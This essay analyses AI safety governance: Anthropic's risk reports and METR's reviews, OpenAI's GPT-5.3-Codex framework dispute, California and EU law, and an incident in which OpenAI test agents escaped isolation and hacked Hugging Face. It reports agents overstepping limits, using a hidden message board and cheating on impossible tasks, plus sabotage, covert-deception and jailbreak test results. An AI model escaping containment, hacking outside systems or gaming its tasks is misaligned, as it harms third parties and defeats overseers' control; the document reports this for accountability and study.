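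Outside the policy, the trust has a stronger but slower power. It can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, but it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's share prospectus.

An outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion. In February 2026, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again in July. A model now qualifies if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and is likely to increase further. Steady or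 slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved difficult to define. The explanation is fair, but the threshold is an odd trigger for an outside review, because an independent opinion would be most useful while the company is still unsure how close it is. Since April, the trust has had the power to request a review, which partly solves this problem.

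Other changes of wording matter for independence. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in a draft. By version 3.4, the company only had to seek comprehensive internal feedback. Under version 2.2, the board and the trust received the company's reasons before it went ahead, whereas they now normally receive them afterwards. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they too will normally be judging a decision the company has already made. Anthropic hopes these reviews will be finished before the board sees a report, and may require this later.

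### The survey of 16 employees

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these documents. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". A later review covers the part of the February 2026 risk report on whether a model might automate research and so bring on other dangers sooner.

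Under version 2.2, the threshold for this danger was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 security and a written argument that the model would not cause harm by pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

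Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be useful. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It argued from the survey that the model could not easily do the job of the company's most junior researchers, and so was not close to automating AI research. It also argued that other kinds of research were not yet close to being automated, because AI research would probably be automated early. METR assessed each step of this argument separately.

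| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate key research and is not very close to it; AI research is an early indicator for other fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
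| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR's main objections were to the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 percent. METR proposed adding an option for chances below 1 percent.

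The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring answer. It opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem. It was more worried about whether employees can estimate such things at all, because developers in its own experiments on AI and programming had been poor at judging AI's effect on their work.

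Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had answered "Unlikely" because they misunderstood the question.

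One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR classed this as a significant problem. It suggested that Anthropic instead say that one person had not answered directly and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50 percent, some only after the follow-up.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which relied on AI being unable to fully automate research. METR noted that progress could accelerate dramatically before full automation. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the dangers Anthropic described could still follow.

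### What the outside review changed

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own testing and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report.

Most of the second kind of evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. Months of uneventful public use came too late to be a reason for approving the release. They can help confirm that it was safe, but the Nimrod also had 30 years of such evidence before its fatal crash. Anthropic had also shown METR more than it published, including examples of the model's mistakes and data on internal use. METR considered this meaningful but still thought it needed outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. The decision was therefore probably right, but the published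 case for it was weak.

The review had little direct effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption, with one significant and one minor criticism removed. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR likewise reviewed the February text and then a revised one, which it received on 3 March and expected the public version to resemble. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revised text generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. The reviews improved the documents but could not have affected the release, because METR began its review of the research section on 6 March, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

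The section contained no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey itself, internal tests, and monitoring for signs of faster progress. Anthropic has since promised to disclose every redaction. That promise covers text the company removes from a report, not evidence it never included.

METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and it let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto embarrassing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Anthropic already promises this in its policy for compulsory reviews, so the voluntary reviews give it more control over publication than compulsory ones would.

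The February report was also out of date almost immediately. Amodei has since said that Anthropic first had models of its stronger Mythos class that same month. METR pointed out that neither the report's argument nor METR's review of it applied to Claude Mythos Preview. The public did not get this careful outside review until May, when the model it covered was no longer Anthropic's strongest.

### From "very low" to "low"

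Anthropic published the second report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the danger posed by misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

The argument behind that rating is the closest thing to a safety case in any of these releases. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that their known faults would probably do little harm. It then argues that a severe hidden fault affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is "very unlikely". Next, it considers hidden faults that appear only in certain situations, and the chance that monitoring and other controls would prevent a catastrophe. Finally, it claims that it has considered the right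 dangers and that the risk of somebody deliberately building in a fault is low.

Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence for its claim that severe hidden faults are "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the current models' behaviour. It considers two of these enough to show only that such a fault is "somewhat unlikely".

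Combining the four lines of evidence is legitimate if they are independent, so the confidence the rating deserves depends on how far they share a weakness. If two checks each miss a hidden fault one time in five and fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25. But both may still miss it one time in five if they share a blind spot, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes or change suddenly as they grow.

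The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model can find errors in a long document, but Claude's review is not an independent check on whether Claude can be trusted.

Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for 11 months without the company noticing, and that this too affected its assessment of the risk, ai.rud.is reports. Such classifiers were central to the safeguards that had made the release of Opus 4 acceptable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had also required the company to state in advance what evidence would show that those safeguards were keeping risk within the accepted range. If Anthropic did so, the evidence it chose was not sensitive enough to reveal the gap.

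In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the reports, because disclosures like this revealed alarming information that Anthropic did not have to share. He found the August report moderately reassuring on balance, assuming Anthropic was not leaving out the worst.

Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes safety goals with deadlines and grades its own progress. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical classifiers that would match the combined efforts of outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as achieved on 6 October, after a comparison with the results of programmes run between April and September. The goal had a pass mark and a deadline, as the first test requires. But Anthropic itself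 judged whether it had met the goal, and missing it would not have delayed any release.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic's most costly known restriction of a model was not triggered by any threshold in its policy. The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for hacking, so a model could in principle be better at hacking than anyone in the world without crossing one. Version 2.2 only listed hacking as an ability to keep under assessment, with staged releases as something to consider.

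Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, but it initially gave access only to a limited set of partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. It later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. General release followed in June, once stronger safeguards against hacking were in place. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Amodei says that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

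There is some evidence that the delay was useful. Anthropic (2026) counts, in its public benefit report, more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software that defenders found with Claude's help before attackers could exploit them. This is the company's own figure, and the flaws remain dangerous until someone repairs them.

Outsiders cannot easily check what the restriction cost Anthropic. Amodei mentioned it while defending the company against criticism, and thezvi thinks that in several of Amodei's examples, Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, which the public could not always see. Still, Anthropic kept a very capable product from most customers for about four months and released it after adding a safeguard. Google later did something similar by offering Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted security specialists.

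On 26 May 2026, shortly before the general release, Anthropic also rewrote its policy's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered a model that could "significantly help" a well-supported team, but now covers one that can take the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. However, the new wording also lowers the scale of disaster from far beyond Covid-19 to something comparable. Anthropic said the new text tracked the danger better. As in May 2025, it would help to know whether the model about to be released would also have stayed below the old threshold.

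### Fuller reasons and fewer forced refusals

The decision on Opus 4 does well on the first two tests, because the rule for doubtful results existed beforehand and the policy stated what would stop a release, although Anthropic had just narrowed one of the standards. It does less well on independent challenge, because the policy made outside comment before an important decision likely but did not require it. The decision-makers could be identified by their positions. The board and the trust were entitled to the underlying reports before the company went ahead, while the public could expect summaries. The process also changed the release by adding safeguards that customers disliked.

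The February case for Opus 4.6 is weaker. Anthropic had written down the threshold, but it chose a survey that could not distinguish a small risk from a large one, and it went back to the employees who gave unwelcome answers. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protection, so crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to write an argument about the model's goals rather than withhold the model. METR's challenge was serious and independent in substance, but it came too late. The case does better than most on the fifth test because METR could question Anthropic and see unpublished evidence.

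Anthropic restricted Mythos even though its policy set no threshold for hacking, which reverses the earlier pattern. Without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept the model restricted for longer or allowed an earlier release. Yet the restriction is the best evidence that somebody at Anthropic can and does delay a valuable product.

The old thresholds still required judgement, because Anthropic had to decide whether a model had crossed a line, and they gave the company a reason to answer no. The survey of 16 employees shows what that incentive can lead to. Under the new policy, Anthropic loses less by admitting that a risk has grown, which probably helps to explain why the August report is so frank. This is also the report's main weakness as a check on the company, since no rule attached a consequence when Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models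 in August.

Anthropic's position is that governments should eventually have the power to block releases, which Amodei called for in June 2026. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Until a law requires developers to do so, Anthropic could restore some of what it gave up without promising to pause alone. Each risk report could state which finding would raise a rating again and what Anthropic would then stop doing.

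## GPT-5.3-Codex: a release measured against the company's own rules and the law

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code. It was the first release the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

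Before 2026, such a complaint would have been about a broken promise. Since January, a California law has required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the dispute over one sentence in OpenAI's framework was also about whether the company had broken the law. The critics' reading of that sentence is more convincing, but nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for settling the question before the release.

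### A rating based on doubt

Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states more cautiously that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It considered a model for this rating only if the model passed the thresholds on three sets of tests. Earlier models had each fallen short on at least one set, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. Its clearest gain was on simulated computer networks, where it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI cautioned that a model could pass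 all three sets and still not be High, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The company applied safeguards against misuse anyway, much as Anthropic had done when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4.

Those safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and asking frequent users of the riskiest functions to prove their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that could get all six sample requests past the monitor. They found six such jailbreaks and 14 that worked only partially. OpenAI decided that these should not block the release and promised to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop its own jailbreak. With 200 attempts at each request in a test set, it obtained a prohibited answer at least once for 78 percent of the requests.

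OpenAI accepted the remaining risk partly because it thought such jailbreaks would be hard to find. The institute's staff found one in ten hours, which weakens that argument, even though they are specialists. OpenAI's other argument, that its monitoring would detect users who succeeded, is more persuasive because an attacker who needs many attempts creates many chances for detection. Readers can debate these points because OpenAI published the figures on release day, which Google and xAI had not done with their models in 2025.

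### The disputed sentence

The Midas Project's complaint concerned harm that a misaligned model causes on its own, which OpenAI's framework distinguishes from harm that a malicious user causes with the model's help. When a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Although the release set off the dispute, this second requirement concerns OpenAI's own use of the model.

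In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and that the rule therefore did not apply.

The framework offers some support for both readings.

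| Part of the framework | What it contains | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required at High | Protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the danger, in the next column | A model that can get past OpenAI's controls could undermine them "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
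| Possible response to long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Unclear, since it may cover only autonomous models |
| Arguments that a safeguards report may use | The model cannot carry out tasks autonomously | The Midas Project's |

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule. A model that can hack but loses track of a long plan is much less likely to escape its developer's control, so a company might reasonably save its strictest internal safeguards for models that can both hack and follow a long plan.

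The list of permitted arguments is the best evidence against that reading. Under the framework, staff can argue in a safeguards report that a model lacks autonomy, but they must set out the evidence and its limitations for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. OpenAI instead used the lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement did not apply. According to the OpenAI spokesperson Nolan quotes, the group did take part in judging the model's autonomy, so the company had not skipped the question. But the system card mentions no safeguards report on internal use, which would have had to list the ways the model could cause harm inside the company and the protection against each.

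At least one outsider had read the rule as the Midas Project did long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum article from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High rating in cybersecurity, though with the qualifier "probably". Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the author of thezvi, and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

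### Whether OpenAI could rule out autonomy

Even on OpenAI's own reading of its framework, its case depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to cause one of the High dangers, such as a cyberattack. That overlaps with the first definition of High in cybersecurity, which is the ability to automate whole attacks. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out such automation in GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is hard to see how it could rule out autonomy. The two abilities are not identical, because autonomy in this sense also requires being able to deceive people where an attack depends on it.

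The test results were mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested the model on a set of multi-stage attacks with realistic constraints, it solved none of them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

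OpenAI therefore treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It applied safeguards against hackers because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was High. It also could not measure the model's autonomy well, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the disputed rule would have applied under either reading.

The choice mattered because OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but with a system that reviewed their actions only afterwards. The company conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report on internal use, but thought the monitoring showed little tendency towards misalignment.

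Apollo Research also tested the model and found low but not zero rates of covert deception. In its sabotage tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo told the model to commit sabotage and gave it short tasks in an isolated setting, so the scores do not show that the model would commit sabotage unprompted or could avoid detection. But Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, the kind OpenAI was making about autonomy.

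Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. There is no direct evidence that such pressure decided OpenAI's reading, but the company announced that reading and the release that depended on it in the same document.

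The Midas Project and Calvin both pointed out that OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Readers would then have seen that the rule had changed and could have asked why. Questions about the same safeguard returned in July 2026, when experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted whether OpenAI had implemented it properly.

### What California requires

In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first American state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced AI models. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In the definition that Counsel Stack reproduces, the model must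 also do something specific, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

California (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or make extensive use of it internally.

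The statute leaves developers to set the thresholds and decide which results should stop a release. A developer has to halt at a certain score only if it has promised to do so, and a promise to "consider" the score requires nothing more than considering it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law in effect requires a company to adopt a plan of its own choice, follow it and be honest about it. He thought this made the alleged breach especially embarrassing.

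The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside involvement, and other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The timing rule addresses critics' complaint about Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's release of Grok 4.

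However, a company can meet all these requirements without saying why it considered the remaining risk acceptable, who made the decision or whether anyone objected. OpenAI goes further than the statute in its Preparedness Framework by promising to publish the reasoning behind major releases.

Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions. However, the rule covers only the published documents, so it doesn't require developers to keep every memo or message behind a decision.

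The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which could protect OpenAI's public denials even if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the law has no similar exception for it.

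### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state's labour code defines these incidents to protect employees. Its definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of models.

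The law's protection for employees may be its most useful part in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the crucial evidence is inside the company. In the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. A covered employee who thought OpenAI had misread its own framework could therefore have taken the documents to the Attorney General. The provision does not list journalists or outside groups such as the Midas Project among the protected recipients.

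Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity. The Midas Project could publish its complaint and ask for an investigation, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California later sued OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident.

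The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. Gallagher points out that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, about 730,000 times the maximum for one violation. A court could count several violations in one release, and losing a case would also damage a company's reputation. But if adding the missing safeguards would have delayed a popular product by even a few weeks, the fine alone would probably not have changed the decision.

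### Who interprets the framework

Like OpenAI, xAI interpreted its own rules in its favour. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that such a model is a poor candidate for an exemption, because a model that carries out tasks on a computer may be more likely to escape control.

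Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. It added that it had done further tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that users had already had access to this newer model for those seven days.

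If that suspicion is correct, customers went a week without a safety report on the model they were using. Google's answer also shows a problem with SB 53. The law lets each developer decide, and describe in its framework, when a modification is large enough to require a new report, so a developer that sets a high threshold will publish less often.

Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards, as happens in accounting, and argues that checking compliance would achieve little if companies could still choose weak rules. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He is probably right about technical details such as which hacking test to use. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was over what an existing sentence meant. Someone other than OpenAI needed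 to interpret it before the company acted on its own reading, and that required no technical standard from the government. An early draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

### The reasons Europe asks for

The European Union asks developers for the explanation that California does not. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

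Under that chapter, a developer must write a model report that describes the model, its risks and its safeguards. The report must also justify accepting the remaining risk and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must explain how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. Such a report resembles a safety case and covers several questions that a Californian transparency report can leave open.

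The company still chooses much of its own standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an example of what a developer's rules might look like based mainly on the Code, leaves some sections as placeholders for a company to complete. A developer that considers a higher level of risk acceptable can write a clear justification for accepting it.

The report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and can include evidence too sensitive to publish because the public may see only a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3 percent fine would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, about the annual rate that Gallagher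 reports for Anthropic in early 2026.

These powers could make the AI Office a forum in Bovens's sense if its staff have the skill and time to challenge the reports. Outsiders will find this hard to judge if they don't see the full reports or the office's questions about them.

### One framework for two legal systems

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to address both Californian and European law. The document serves as the framework that California's statute requires and as the public summary, for Europe, of a fuller safety framework. OpenAI also uses one type of report for both, called a model report in Europe and a transparency report in California, and publishes details of the assessments in its system cards.

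The European rules have widened what OpenAI assesses. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the new document includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections. The approach is tentative, because OpenAI defines levels of danger for hacking but not for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

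OpenAI also promises to update a European report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined its reasons for accepting a risk, such as a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. Twice a year it will consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if a stronger model is due within a month or if the current model is similarly safe or safer. This is more useful than a justification that nobody revisits after launch, although OpenAI decides when its grounds are reasonable.

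More important for the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the new framework omits the sentence about misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, though it repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High hacking ability under the name "Tier 2". OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" instead. The new framework also omits the duty to halt development at the Critical level. Both rules remain in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

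If OpenAI used a similar model internally today without the disputed safeguards, California would therefore have a harder case to make. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, because OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could answer that it had named the other document as its legal framework. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to what OpenAI says about either document.

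Anthropic had separated its documents earlier, just before SB 53 took effect. It published a compliance framework that, according to Gallagher, defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed scaling policy stayed voluntary. A company may have a reasonable motive for such a split, since it may hesitate to make ambitious promises if every missed detail could lead to a penalty. But the split also makes the stricter promises, which outsiders most want to enforce, the hardest to enforce in court.

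### The law's first year and New York's version

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the Californian approach as a first step. It argues that governments may fix bad policies in place if they write rules too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait too long. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

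During the law's first year, models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that had previously been hypothetical. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They also think the state still has to decide how detailed a framework must be. If companies had been required to state exactly when each safeguard applies, there would have been much less room for the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex.

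Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the issue: one of its writers is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI. These moves show that companies and their supervisors recruit from the same small pool of experts, but they do not discredit the report's proposals.

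New York has adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) explains that this law, too, requires a transparency report by the time of release and accepts a system card as that report. The law forbids companies to mislead regulators, who will receive confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

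## The Hugging Face incident: approvals for models used only inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can carry out computer tasks by itself. A research prototype drove most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release it, so it never went through the usual release decision, which comes with a system card. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models.

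### Harm before release

Long before customers use a model, its developer trains it on tasks that involve real software tools, tests it with some safeguards switched off, and may use it for work on the company's own code and research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model with this access could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Outsiders could steal the model, and employees could misuse it.

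Approvals for internal use have nevertheless had almost no outside audience. When Google and xAI released models without safety reports in 2025, people noticed the omission within days because they could use the models, but nobody outside a company notices when a research team starts running a new one. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on models used only internally.

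Even officials tend to think in terms of releases. When a group of state attorneys general demanded answers about the attack, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released".

### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the test without the classifiers that block customers' dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in isolated virtual environments without direct access to the internet. OpenAI describes these environments in detail but does not name anyone who approved running the models in them.

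Two OpenAI models took part in the attack. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. The other was a prototype of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of employees used the prototype.

Switching off the classifiers made sense for a test of hacking ability, but it made the remaining protections more important. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests, as the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The test also lacked the standing instructions that tell customers' versions to stay within the limits of a task. It is less clear that the test had to leave these out. In experiments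 after the incident, OpenAI found that its customer setup could reduce the rate of attempts to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

The test itself encouraged the agents to look for shortcuts. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A reviewer who knew that OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent could have asked beforehand what it would do with a task it could not complete.

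### What staff had noticed since May

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board or grasp its significance |
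| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The repaired service was running again | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
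| 20 July | Evidence that linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

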